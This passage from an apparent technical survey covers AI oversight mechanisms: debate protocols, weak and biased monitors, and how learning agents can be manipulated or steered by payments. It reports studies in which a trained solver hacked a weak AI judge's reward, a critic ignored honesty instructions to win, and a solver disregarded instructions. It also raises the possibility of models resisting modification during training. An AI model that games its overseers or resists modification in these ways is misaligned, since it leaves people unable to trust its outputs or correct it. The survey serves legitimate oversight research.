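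The baselines also gave the solver little reason to decline. A wrong answer and a refusal both earned nothing with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and also when the solver trained alone. In the default table, both earned 0.1 once the auditor stopped catching errors. Four of the controller's eight tables gave a higher reward for declining than for an uncaught error, and using one of these throughout training might have achieved part of the reduction. The controller used each table between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, so switching at random might have worked as well. Agarwal and colleagues don't report a comparison with either alternative. They do show that a fixed reward for declining can lead to far too many refusals, because a solver that trained alone and earned 0.1 for declining ended up refusing 97.5% of the problems.

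A run with a smaller auditor of 3 billion parameters also ended with a positive score by the principal's values. Each result comes from a single training run on code, where running a program shows whether it works. The researchers did not test the method with a judge that makes mistakes, on tasks without a clear right answer, or for whether the two agents could learn to collude.

### Debate as a zero-sum game

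If no test can settle a question, the principal needs a judge, who may know much less than the agents. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue the question before such a judge. Their debate is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so each debater benefits from exposing the other's errors.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value. The agent traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that uses a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company has installed. The judge can check this without understanding the rest of the program.

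The honest debater is meant to win because a false conclusion must depend on a false step, and the honest debater can keep pursuing the part of the argument that contains it. If each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. The 2018 paper proved that debate lets a judge decide questions far too complex to work out alone. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step.

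### Arguments that are too costly to check

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false, but can only guess which. If the debate continues in this way for six rounds, the opponent will find the error about once in a million debates.

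Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments on debate. A protocol from 2024 avoids it by making debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a human to judge. This gives up the main advantage of debate, that debaters only have to spell out the part they disagree about.

### Prover-estimator debate

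Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol changes what the opponent has to do. One agent, the *prover*, answers the question and argues for its answer. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
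3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together, these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one, the prover earns an amount proportional to the difference if it named the right direction, and loses that amount if it named the wrong one. The estimator's reward is the opposite.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the agents repeat the process on it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

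In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with being certain that the number is not prime. The dishonest prover can't find the false claim either, so if it picks a claim and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

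Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's expected payoff. With d rounds of subclaims and a number ρ that measures how sensitive the argument is to errors:

- An honest prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however the estimator plays.
- For any prover, some estimator can limit its payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly.

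A prover that commits to a strategy and expects the estimator to respond well therefore does best by answering almost every question correctly. The protocol also gives a stronger training signal. With six rounds of ten subclaims each, guessing finds the error once in a million debates, but if ρ is 2, a useful signal should appear after on the order of 64 debates.

The honest prover's guarantee requires a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of differing from what the prover says, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof that needs all of its 100 steps, one error is enough, so ρ is 100. An estimator can defeat such a proof, even a correct one, by expressing slight doubt about every step. The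 protocol then rejects a true conclusion, but instability does not help a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check mathematical steps and debating only the rest. They corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

The estimator may need far more computing power than the prover if there are many subclaims. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have. It shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will produce one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report a negative result from what they describe as the first full test of the protocol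 with language models, although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory.

The theory also assumes that debaters try to win. UK AISI lists as an open question how the game would change if an AI system knew it was in training and wanted to avoid being modified.

### What happens when models train on debate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate questions about a text. The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with these debaters than with debaters trained only on examples. Training a single advocate to persuade the judge produced no such gain. However, the judge did nearly as well when two advocates argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, so the rebuttals may have added little.

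In those experiments, the researchers wanted the judge to choose the right answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model to solve problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's judgements serve as the reward, so the trained model can hack the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

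Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution as the solver, then a critique of it as the critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training. It read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's was the remaining share. The table compares this method's highest accuracy on held-out problems with that of two other training methods.

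| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, both the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy held up. A principal without the correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

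The agents also learned to follow their incentives over their instructions. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. By the end of training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It learned to ignore this instruction during training and reached about the same peak accuracy as in the earlier runs.

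A zero-sum reward alone did not make the debates honest. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they stopped the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. When they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with a critique alone.

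The evidence comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with the correct answers. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, so slower learning may explain some of their stability. The problems were all mathematical, with definite answers, and a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one on questions of value or taste.

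In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) identify two conditions for a critic to help: it must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check its claims instead of just summarising them. They studied only judging and did not train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the judge can limit how well the critic trains. Their critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

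### A weak monitor with a bias of its own

The judge in a debate wants the right answer. Bergemann and colleagues ask what a principal can do if the overseer wants something else. They return to the model in which an agent sees the right action, a number between 0 and 1, but prefers a number that is higher by the amount of its bias. The overseer is a weak monitor that cannot see the right action but knows the agent's bias, perhaps from reading the agent's reasoning. The monitor also prefers a number higher than the right action, by the amount of its own bias.

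The principal can give the monitor more or less power. The monitor might only approve the agent or replace it with a fixed action of 0.5. It might choose which actions to permit, or it might set the agent's rewards. If the monitor's bias is 0.1, the principal's expected losses are as follows:

| The monitor can | Agent's bias is 0 | Agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
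| Choose permissions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the agent's rewards can remove the agent's bias completely, but it replaces that bias with its own. Under these assumptions, simple approval is best for the principal if fewer than about 9% of agents have the bias of 0.3. Letting the monitor choose permissions is best between about 9% and 12%, and letting it set rewards is best above that.

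The principal can do better still by writing the reward schedules itself, one for each possible bias of the agent, and letting the monitor choose among them. If the agent's bias is 0.3, the matching schedule subtracts 0.6 for every unit of action, which exactly cancels the bias, so the agent picks the right number. But a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would rather choose the schedule for 0.2, since the agent would then exceed the right number by 0.1.

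To prevent this, every schedule also permits two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, and prohibits everything else outside the range from 0 to 1. The rewards for these extreme actions attract the agent only if the monitor has chosen a schedule that doesn't match the agent's bias. If the monitor wrongly chooses the schedule for a bias of 0.2, the agent takes the action 1.8 whenever the right number is above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss is then 0.056, compared with 0.01 for choosing correctly.

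Bergemann and colleagues prove that with such a menu, the monitor always does best by choosing the matching schedule, and the agent then takes the principal's preferred action. The principal needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias. The extreme actions in the example work for any bias up to about 0.17 in either direction, and larger biases require more extreme actions.

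The proof keeps the original model's assumptions, such as squared losses. The principal must commit to the menu, and the rewards it offers must be free and unlimited. The agent must respond to those rewards exactly as the theory predicts. The monitor must care about the result, because otherwise the extreme actions would not deter it.

The monitor must also know the agent's bias exactly. If it unknowingly misread the bias by 0.05 in the example, the agent would take an extreme action 5% of the time, and the principal's expected loss would be about 0.036. If a monitor that was free to set the rewards made the same mistake, the expected loss would be at most 0.023. The extreme actions that keep a well-informed monitor honest can therefore increase the principal's loss when the monitor misreads the bias.

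## Learning algorithms that opponents can and cannot manipulate

The mechanisms described so far assume that each agent plays its best response, as though it had worked out the equilibrium in advance. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, adjusting their behavior according to the payoffs they receive. Another player who knows how such an agent adjusts may be able to steer it into behavior its principal would not choose.

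Learning by trial and error is still often the only practical option. To compute an equilibrium, an agent must know every player's payoffs, and even then the computation may be too hard. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that under standard assumptions no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. A learner needs to know only its own payoffs, but it gets a weaker guarantee, which theorists state in terms of regret.

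### Regret and swap regret

Suppose an agent picks one of k actions in each of n rounds, and then sees what every action would have earned. Let uᵢ(a) be what action a would have earned in round i, and aᵢ the action the agent took. Its regret per round is

Regret = (1/n) × [maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ)]

This compares the agent's earnings with those of the best single action in hindsight. Swap regret uses a more demanding comparison:

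Swap regret = (1/n) × max_f Σᵢ [uᵢ(f(aᵢ)) − uᵢ(aᵢ)]

Here f is a rule that assigns a substitute to each action, such as "play Mid wherever you played Right, and change nothing else". Some of these rules replace every action with a single fixed action, so swap regret is never smaller than regret. An algorithm has *no regret* if its regret per round falls towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the other players do. It has *no swap regret* if the same is true of its swap regret per round.

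The obvious method, always choosing the action with the best record so far, fails this test. An opponent that can predict the agent's next action can arrange for that action to earn 0 and every other action to earn 1. The agent then earns nothing, although some fixed action would have earned at least 0.5 per round on average. The same strategy works against any learner that doesn't randomise.

*Exponential weights*, one of the standard no-regret algorithms, plays each action with a probability proportional to

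(1 + η)^(U(a)/h)

where U(a) is what the action would have earned in total so far, h is the largest possible payoff and η is the learning rate. Suppose two actions have totals of 3 and 1 and the largest payoff is 1. With a learning rate of 1, their weights are 8 and 2, so the agent plays the better one 80% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.01, it does so 50.5% of the time. A low rate keeps the agent from overreacting to a misleading streak, but makes it slower to learn. With a suitable rate, expected regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n), which for two actions and 10,000 rounds is 0.017.

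In 2007 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. The agent runs k copies of the algorithm, one for each action. In each round it consults one copy at random and plays the action that copy recommends. It sets the probabilities so that it consults each action's copy exactly as often as it plays that action. With two actions, A and B, if the copy for A recommends A 90% of the time and the copy for B recommends A 30% of the time, the agent consults A's copy 75% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Each copy learns from a round in proportion to its chance of being consulted, so the copy for A learns whether another action would have been better when the agent played A. The agent's swap regret is at most k times the regret of a single copy.

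### The equilibria that learners reach

In a *correlated equilibrium*, a hypothetical mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its part, and each player does best to follow whatever it is told. A traffic light works this way, since a driver who sees red expects the other driver to see green and so prefers to stop. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, each player only has to prefer following the mediator to choosing one fixed action in advance.

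If no player has any regret, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and if no player has any swap regret, it is a correlated equilibrium. To see why, suppose a mediator picks a past round at random and tells each player to repeat its action from that round. A player would gain by disobeying exactly when it has regret of the corresponding kind.

These results concern the whole record of play, and the players' current actions may still cycle forever. The outcome may also be poor. Two coding agents that always use the worse file format, as in the Hi-lo game, have no regret of either kind, because neither would have gained by switching alone.

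### Manipulating a standard learner

The *Stackelberg value* of a game is the most a leader can earn by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the follower plays its best response. Against a single no-regret learner, a leader can generally earn about this much by playing the same strategy in every round, since the learner eventually finds its best response. A learning algorithm is *manipulable* if, in some game, a leader can keep earning more than the Stackelberg value by changing its strategy over time.

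Hartline demonstrates manipulation with a game in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. With one small payoff set at 0.1, the payoffs are as follows, the leader's first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, which would earn the leader 2, but a learner that expects Down prefers Mid. Right is a best response only if the leader plays Up at least half the time, and the leader then averages at most 0 from Right. The leader also earns 0 when the learner plays Left and loses 2 when the learner plays Mid, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

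Now suppose the leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. For simplicity, assume the learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. Exponential weights shifts more gradually, but in a long enough game the result is nearly the same. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total.

| After | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's action in this phase | Leader's total |
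|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rounds of Up | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 50 rounds of Down | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 450 more rounds of Down | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

The leader earns 0.9 per round, and would earn closer to 1 if the payoff of 0.1 were smaller. This works because the learner evaluates Mid on its whole history. Mid did so badly while the leader played Up that its total catches up only in the last round, even though it has been the best action since the leader switched to Down.

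The learner ends with no regret, because it earned 0 in total and no fixed action would have earned more. The leader has no regret either, because playing Down throughout would also have earned it 900 against the same actions. The record is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. But in the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, Mid would have earned it 450, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round and the record is not a correlated equilibrium.

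A learning algorithm is called *mean-based* if it almost never plays an action whose average payoff so far is clearly worse than another action's. Exponential weights and many other standard methods are mean-based, and all mean-based algorithms are manipulable. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites a result that an auctioneer facing a mean-based bidder can design an auction that changes over time and captures the bidder's entire gain. An AI agent that bids for a company could therefore meet a no-regret target while the company gains nothing from the purchases.

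### Why a learner with no swap regret escapes

A learner with no swap regret effectively keeps a separate record for each action it plays. In the Up and Down game, it too would play Left at first and then switch to Right. But its record for Right would start empty and cover only rounds in which the leader plays Down. Mid would immediately look better than Right by 1 per round, so the learner would switch to Mid, where the leader loses 2 per round.

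Hartline gives a short proof that such a learner always escapes if the game is finite and the players have no private information:

1. Sort the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, let ρ be how much more per round the best substitute for b would have earned in the rounds where the learner played b.
2. In those rounds, b was within ρ of a best response to the leader's mix of actions. The leader's average payoff there is therefore no more than it could earn by committing to some mix against which b is within ρ of a best response.
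3. If ρ is zero, that amount is at most the Stackelberg value. As ρ rises, the amount can exceed the Stackelberg value by at most Cρ, where C is a constant that depends only on the game.
4. Averaging over the learner's actions gives

Leader's payoff per round ≤ Stackelberg value + C × swap regret

As swap regret falls to zero, so does the most the leader can gain by manipulation. In the Up and Down game C is 2, so with a swap regret of 0.45 the leader can earn at most 0.9, which is what it earned.

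A learner with no swap regret is also easier to lead honestly. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a leader that must find its best strategy by experiment. It shows that the number of rounds the leader needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game if the learner has no swap regret, but can grow exponentially against some mean-based learners. A principal that wants to steer an agent by setting its incentives therefore has its own reason to prefer an agent with no swap regret.

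### Where the guarantee is weak

Protection can take a long time because C can be very large. In another of Hartline's examples, the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if it answers Up with Right. Both earn nothing otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best response to Up is Right. But the learner loses only 0.01 by choosing Left, so C is 100, and a swap regret of 0.005 allows the leader to earn 0.5 per round. To hold the leader to 0.1, the learner must bring its swap regret down to 0.001. For an algorithm set up for payoffs between 0 and 1, the best bound Hartline gives guarantees this only after about 5.5 million rounds.

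Resisting manipulation is also not always in the learner's interest, and can leave both players worse off. Suppose the Up and Down game is changed so that the learner gets an extra 1 whenever the leader plays Down, and the leader gets 0.1 whenever the learner plays Left. The learner's extra payoff doesn't depend on its own action, so the learner behaves as before. If the leader again plays 500 rounds of Up and 500 of Down, it earns 0.955 per round and the learner earns 0.5. Against a learner with no swap regret, the leader can earn only 0.1 per round, and when it does, the learner also earns at most 0.1.

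Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore ask only whether some other algorithm would do at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some. In certain games, another algorithm improves on exponential weights in this way. No algorithm improves in this way on one with no swap regret, but the same is true of infinitely many other algorithms. The proof represents each algorithm by its *menu*, the set of long-run outcomes that an opponent can bring about against it. All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. A designer who has a good idea of what the opponent wants can start from this smallest menu and add outcomes that would benefit both sides.

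The guarantee needs a stronger condition when players have private information, as in most auctions, or act several times in sequence, as in bargaining. An agent that makes two yes-or-no decisions and says yes to each half the time might be alternating between "yes to both" and "no to both", or between "yes only to the first" and "yes only to the second". A rule that replaces one plan with another can give different results in the two cases, so swap regret has no single definition in these games.

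Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, propose a measure called *profile swap regret*. It breaks the average record of play down into pairs of strategies, one for each player, and calculates how much the learner would have gained by playing its best response in every pair. If the record can be broken down in several ways, the measure uses the one that gives the lowest regret. They prove that a learner in a two-player game of this kind is safe from manipulation if and only if its profile swap regret vanishes, and they construct efficient algorithms that achieve this. However, calculating the measure from a record of play is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in all cases is unlikely to exist. An outsider who audits an agent by its regret may therefore be unable to confirm from its behaviour that it resists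 manipulation, even if its designer built it to.

### Several learners can be manipulated together

All these results concern one learner and one leader, but an online marketplace may have many sellers whose pricing agents all learn at once. The owner of the marketplace sets the rules and sees more data than any seller. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a three-player game in which the leader is no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value, because the two no-regret learners need not settle on the responses it wants.

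*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) examines when a group of learners is *jointly non-manipulable*, meaning that the leader can do no better by varying its behaviour than by committing to one fixed, possibly random, strategy. It shows that a group can be manipulable even if each learner has no swap regret.

In one example, a leader and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner wants to match the leader, and the leader wants the learners to differ from each other. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights. If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, both numbers have about the same total payoff for each learner, so each learner chooses each number about half the time. The learners randomise independently, so they differ in half the rounds and the leader earns an average of 0.5 per round.

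Suppose the leader instead tosses a fair coin every round. A run of 1s then makes both learners favour 1 together, so they differ less often. If both choose 1 with probability 0.7, for instance, they differ only 42% of the time. Over a long game the leader earns about 0.49, and a biased coin is no better. Alternating therefore has a small advantage that never disappears. In this case the learners lose nothing by it, since each matches the leader half the time either way. Collina and colleagues value joint non-manipulability mainly because it makes the leader predictable. An owner that gains nothing by varying its behaviour has no reason to do so, and the sellers don't need to work out what it wants.

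The learners could solve the problem by sharing secret random numbers and acting as a single player. Competing sellers may not trust one another enough for this, and regulators often restrict what they can share. The algorithms in the paper avoid it. They aim for a set of target outcomes in which the leader plays a fixed mix of actions and the learners play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, given that mix. Averages of such outcomes also belong to the set. Each round works as follows:

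1. Every learner keeps the same running total of the differences between actual play and the targets chosen so far.
2. Every learner imagines a game in which the learners have their real payoffs but the leader's payoff is to make those accumulated differences larger.
3. They all compute the same Nash equilibrium of this game, and each plays its own part in it.
4. The real leader acts. The learners add to the total the difference between what happened and the equilibrium they computed, which serves as the target for that round.

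The imaginary leader was already widening the gap as much as it could, so no action by the real leader can push play further in that direction. Play in a single round may be far from the target set, but after T rounds the average of all play is within √(2/T) of it, which is 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. A further modification ensures that the leader can reach every target outcome with a fixed strategy, so it gains nothing by varying its play.

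The scheme requires every learner to follow it and to have access to the other learners' payoffs, but not the leader's. In an extended version, each learner compares its payoff with what it would have received if the others had complied. If the difference grows too large, it switches permanently to an ordinary algorithm with no swap regret. When a learner defects, the joint guarantee ends, but each remaining learner still has no swap regret.

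Collina and colleagues prove that, in general, no method takes less computation than finding a Nash equilibrium in every round, which learning was supposed to avoid. Their construction takes any two-player game whose equilibrium is hard to find, has two learners play it repeatedly, and adds a leader that can bet on their mistakes. For example, one bet pays the leader whatever the first learner would have gained by switching to action 3. The leader can also decline to bet and earn nothing.

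The leader sees the learners' probabilities before it acts. Whenever these are not an equilibrium, some learner could gain by switching, and the leader can place a bet that earns that gain. No bet earns more than zero on average against learners in equilibrium. Learners that keep the leader's average payoff close to zero must therefore be close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds, so one can find an approximate equilibrium by running them and picking a round at random. If the learners were computationally efficient, this would be an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria, which computer scientists believe is impossible in general.

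Learners can be easier to protect in particular games. In repeated auctions for a single item, researchers had already found efficient algorithms that protect several bidders at once, including those in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026). These algorithms rely on the structure of an auction and on the knowledge that the seller wants revenue.

### How language models play

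A language model that plays a game repeatedly can learn from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, without further training. It was not designed to have low regret, so only experiments can show whether it does. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports early tests in which the regret of several models grew more slowly than the number of rounds in most settings, as it does for a no-regret algorithm. It also reports simple cases in which GPT-4's regret did not grow this slowly.

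Later results depend heavily on the kind of game. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, tables of random payoffs for two-player zero-sum games. The model had to propose a strategy for each player. The researchers added up the two players' regrets and counted an answer as a success if the sum was below 10% of its possible maximum. The model did well on famous games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma but poorly on anonymous tables, even when the researchers took the best of four attempts:

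| Actions per player | Untrained model | Model trained on solved games | Simple cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 100% | 72% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 74% |
| 5 | 2% | 61% | 28% |
| 7 | 0% | 32% | 10% |

The cautious rule, which picks the single action with the best worst case, beat the untrained model at every game size. Showing the untrained model three solved examples cut its success on the smallest games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues conclude that it was recalling textbook answers instead of computing. The trained model had seen only games with two or three actions per player. What it learned carried over to larger games in part, but on games with five actions its first attempt succeeded only 33% of the time. A second training method, which rewarded low regret without showing any solutions, averaged 37% on these games, with runs ranging from 14% to 58%.

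The model was small and answered without tools. A model that can run code could solve such games with linear programming, as the researchers did to produce their training examples.

Results are more favourable in repeated games. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play five games for at least 200 rounds each, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which a buyer cannot tell whether a seller's goods are of high quality. When the model predicted its opponent's next move before choosing its own, its play in rounds 190 to 200 was consistent with a Nash equilibrium in every run of every game. When it made no prediction and its reasoning was switched off, its play was still consistent with an equilibrium in four of the games, but never in the buyer-seller game.

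The test was easy to pass. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both constant confession and constant silence passed, because threats of retaliation can sustain silence in a repeated game. The prompts also described possible strategies, and several of the games are well known, so the model may have recognised them. Kang proves that agents of a certain kind eventually come close to equilibrium play, but the proof assumes that each agent initially gives some weight to the strategy its opponents are actually using. The proof also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, where players must randomise. The random tables in Nie and colleagues' tests often require randomising too, which may explain part of the contrast.

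Neither experiment shows how a model performs against an opponent that is trying to manipulate it. Playing near equilibrium against a copy of itself is weak evidence that a model can resist manipulation, since the learner in the Up and Down game also did well until the leader changed its behaviour. How an agent receives its history may also matter. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) treats this as a design choice in repeated routing games, where an agent's prompt can list its past payoffs or its regret, and can include or omit what other agents did.

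Developers could also train models to minimise regret directly. Park and colleagues proposed this method, which requires no examples of correct play, and reported improvements in the cases where models had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) studies what a very small model of the type underlying language models learns from such training. Training on ordinary regret can produce a standard no-regret learner, while training on swap regret can produce several such learners working in parallel, much like the copies in Blum and Mansour's method. If this also holds for full-sized models, a developer's choice between the two measures would affect whether opponents can manipulate the finished agent.

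## Payments and contracts that lead learning agents to a chosen outcome

The owner of an online marketplace cannot choose the learning algorithms of the agents that trade there, but can pay the agents to behave differently. This may cost less than it seems, because a promised payment can change what agents do even if the owner never has to make it.

### Promises that cost nothing

Monderer and Tennenholtz first presented this idea in 2003 and developed it in *K-Implementation* (2011). They imagine a payer who can influence a game only by promising the players money that depends on what they all do. The payer cannot change the rules, forbid an action or fine anyone.

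In a game called the stag hunt, two agents each choose between stag and hare. Hare always earns 3. Stag earns 4 each if both agents hunt it, and nothing for an agent that hunts it alone. "Both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are equilibria, and hare is the safer choice. Suppose a payer promises 4 to any agent that hunts stag alone. One agent's payoffs are then as follows:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
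|---|---|---|
| **Stag, without the promise** | 4 | 0 |
| **Stag, with the promise** | 4 | 4 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 3 |

The promise makes stag a dominant strategy. Both agents therefore hunt stag, neither hunts alone, and the payer owes nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest price of making a chosen outcome dominant is

cost = Σᵢ max [Uᵢ(any action) − Uᵢ(target action)]

where Uᵢ is agent i's payoff when all the others play their part in the target. In words, the payer must give each agent what it could gain by abandoning the target alone. The price is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner can gain 1 by confessing while the other keeps silent, so silence costs the payer 2. The prisoners' combined payoff also rises by 2, from 4 to 6, so the payer needs some reason of its own to want their silence.

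The payer must be able to observe what the agents do, and the agents must believe its promise to pay. In this model, the payer's only power is its reliability, and no one else enforces the promise.

In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) apply the idea to companies that decide which AI agents to deploy. In one example, two companies' negotiating agents can communicate in free text or in a structured format. If both use free text, the first company earns 5 and the second earns 3. If both use the structured format, the first earns 3 and the second earns 5. If they use different formats, each loses 2. A platform promises to pay the first company 6 if it uses free text while the second uses the structured format. Free text is then the first company's best choice whichever format the second uses, so the second does best to use free text too. Because the formats match, the platform pays nothing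 to bring about the outcome that favors the first company.

A payment could be a discount on computing or on calls to a model. The company receives the payment, so it influences the agent only through the company's choice of agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that could make or enforce such payments.

Agents can also exploit a promised payment by acting together. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe two agents that each choose a fast or a slow server. The fast server is worth 6 to an agent using it alone and the slow one is worth 4, but sharing a server halves its value to each agent. The payer promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast server and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one. Agents acting separately then choose different servers and earn 10 in total. If they can divide their winnings, however, they can both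 choose the fast server and earn 16 in total, including the promised 10. With promises of 2 and 5 instead, agents acting separately would still choose different servers, and they would no longer gain by acting together.

### Steering agents that learn

When learning agents make mistakes, the payer has to make the payments it promised. If each agent in the stag hunt chooses hare at random in 10% of rounds, one of them hunts stag alone in 18% of rounds, and the promise costs an average of 0.72 per round. In other games, a free promise makes the target only as good as the alternatives in some situations, so a learner may never settle on it.

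In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2026, first presented in 2024), Zhang, Farina and colleagues ask how little a payer can spend to steer agents if it knows the game but nothing about them except a limit on their regret.

No fixed total budget is always enough to steer learning agents to the chosen outcome. The proof constructs agents that qualify as no-regret learners but settle on the worse of two equilibria, leaving it only in rounds when the payer's current offers make it unstable. In each of those rounds, their actions cost the payer more than half a unit, so a payer with a budget of 100 can move them away fewer than 200 times. After that, they return to the worse equilibrium permanently.

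Total spending must therefore keep growing, but the average per round can shrink to zero. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In each round, an agent that plays its part in the target receives

- a small bonus α if all the others do so too
- 1 + α if any of them does not

An agent that departs from the target receives no payment. The extra 1 compensates an agent for other agents' departures, so playing the target is better than any other action by at least α. Each departure therefore adds at least α to the agent's regret, so an agent with low regret cannot depart often.

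A larger bonus brings the agents into line sooner but costs more. If there are n agents, each with regret of at most R(T) after T rounds, Zhang, Farina and colleagues set α to √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T. They prove that the average payment to each agent, and the distance between the agents' average play and the target, are then both at most 2√ε. With two agents whose regret is at most √T, the guarantee is as follows:

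| Rounds | Bonus α | Limit on average payment | Limit on total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.089 | 0.18 | 180,000 |
| 100 million | 0.028 | 0.057 | 5.7 million |
| 10 billion | 0.009 | 0.018 | 180 million |

The stag hunt needs no bonus, because the promise of 4 already makes stag better than hare by 1 in every case. In this game, the cost per round falls as the agents make fewer mistakes.

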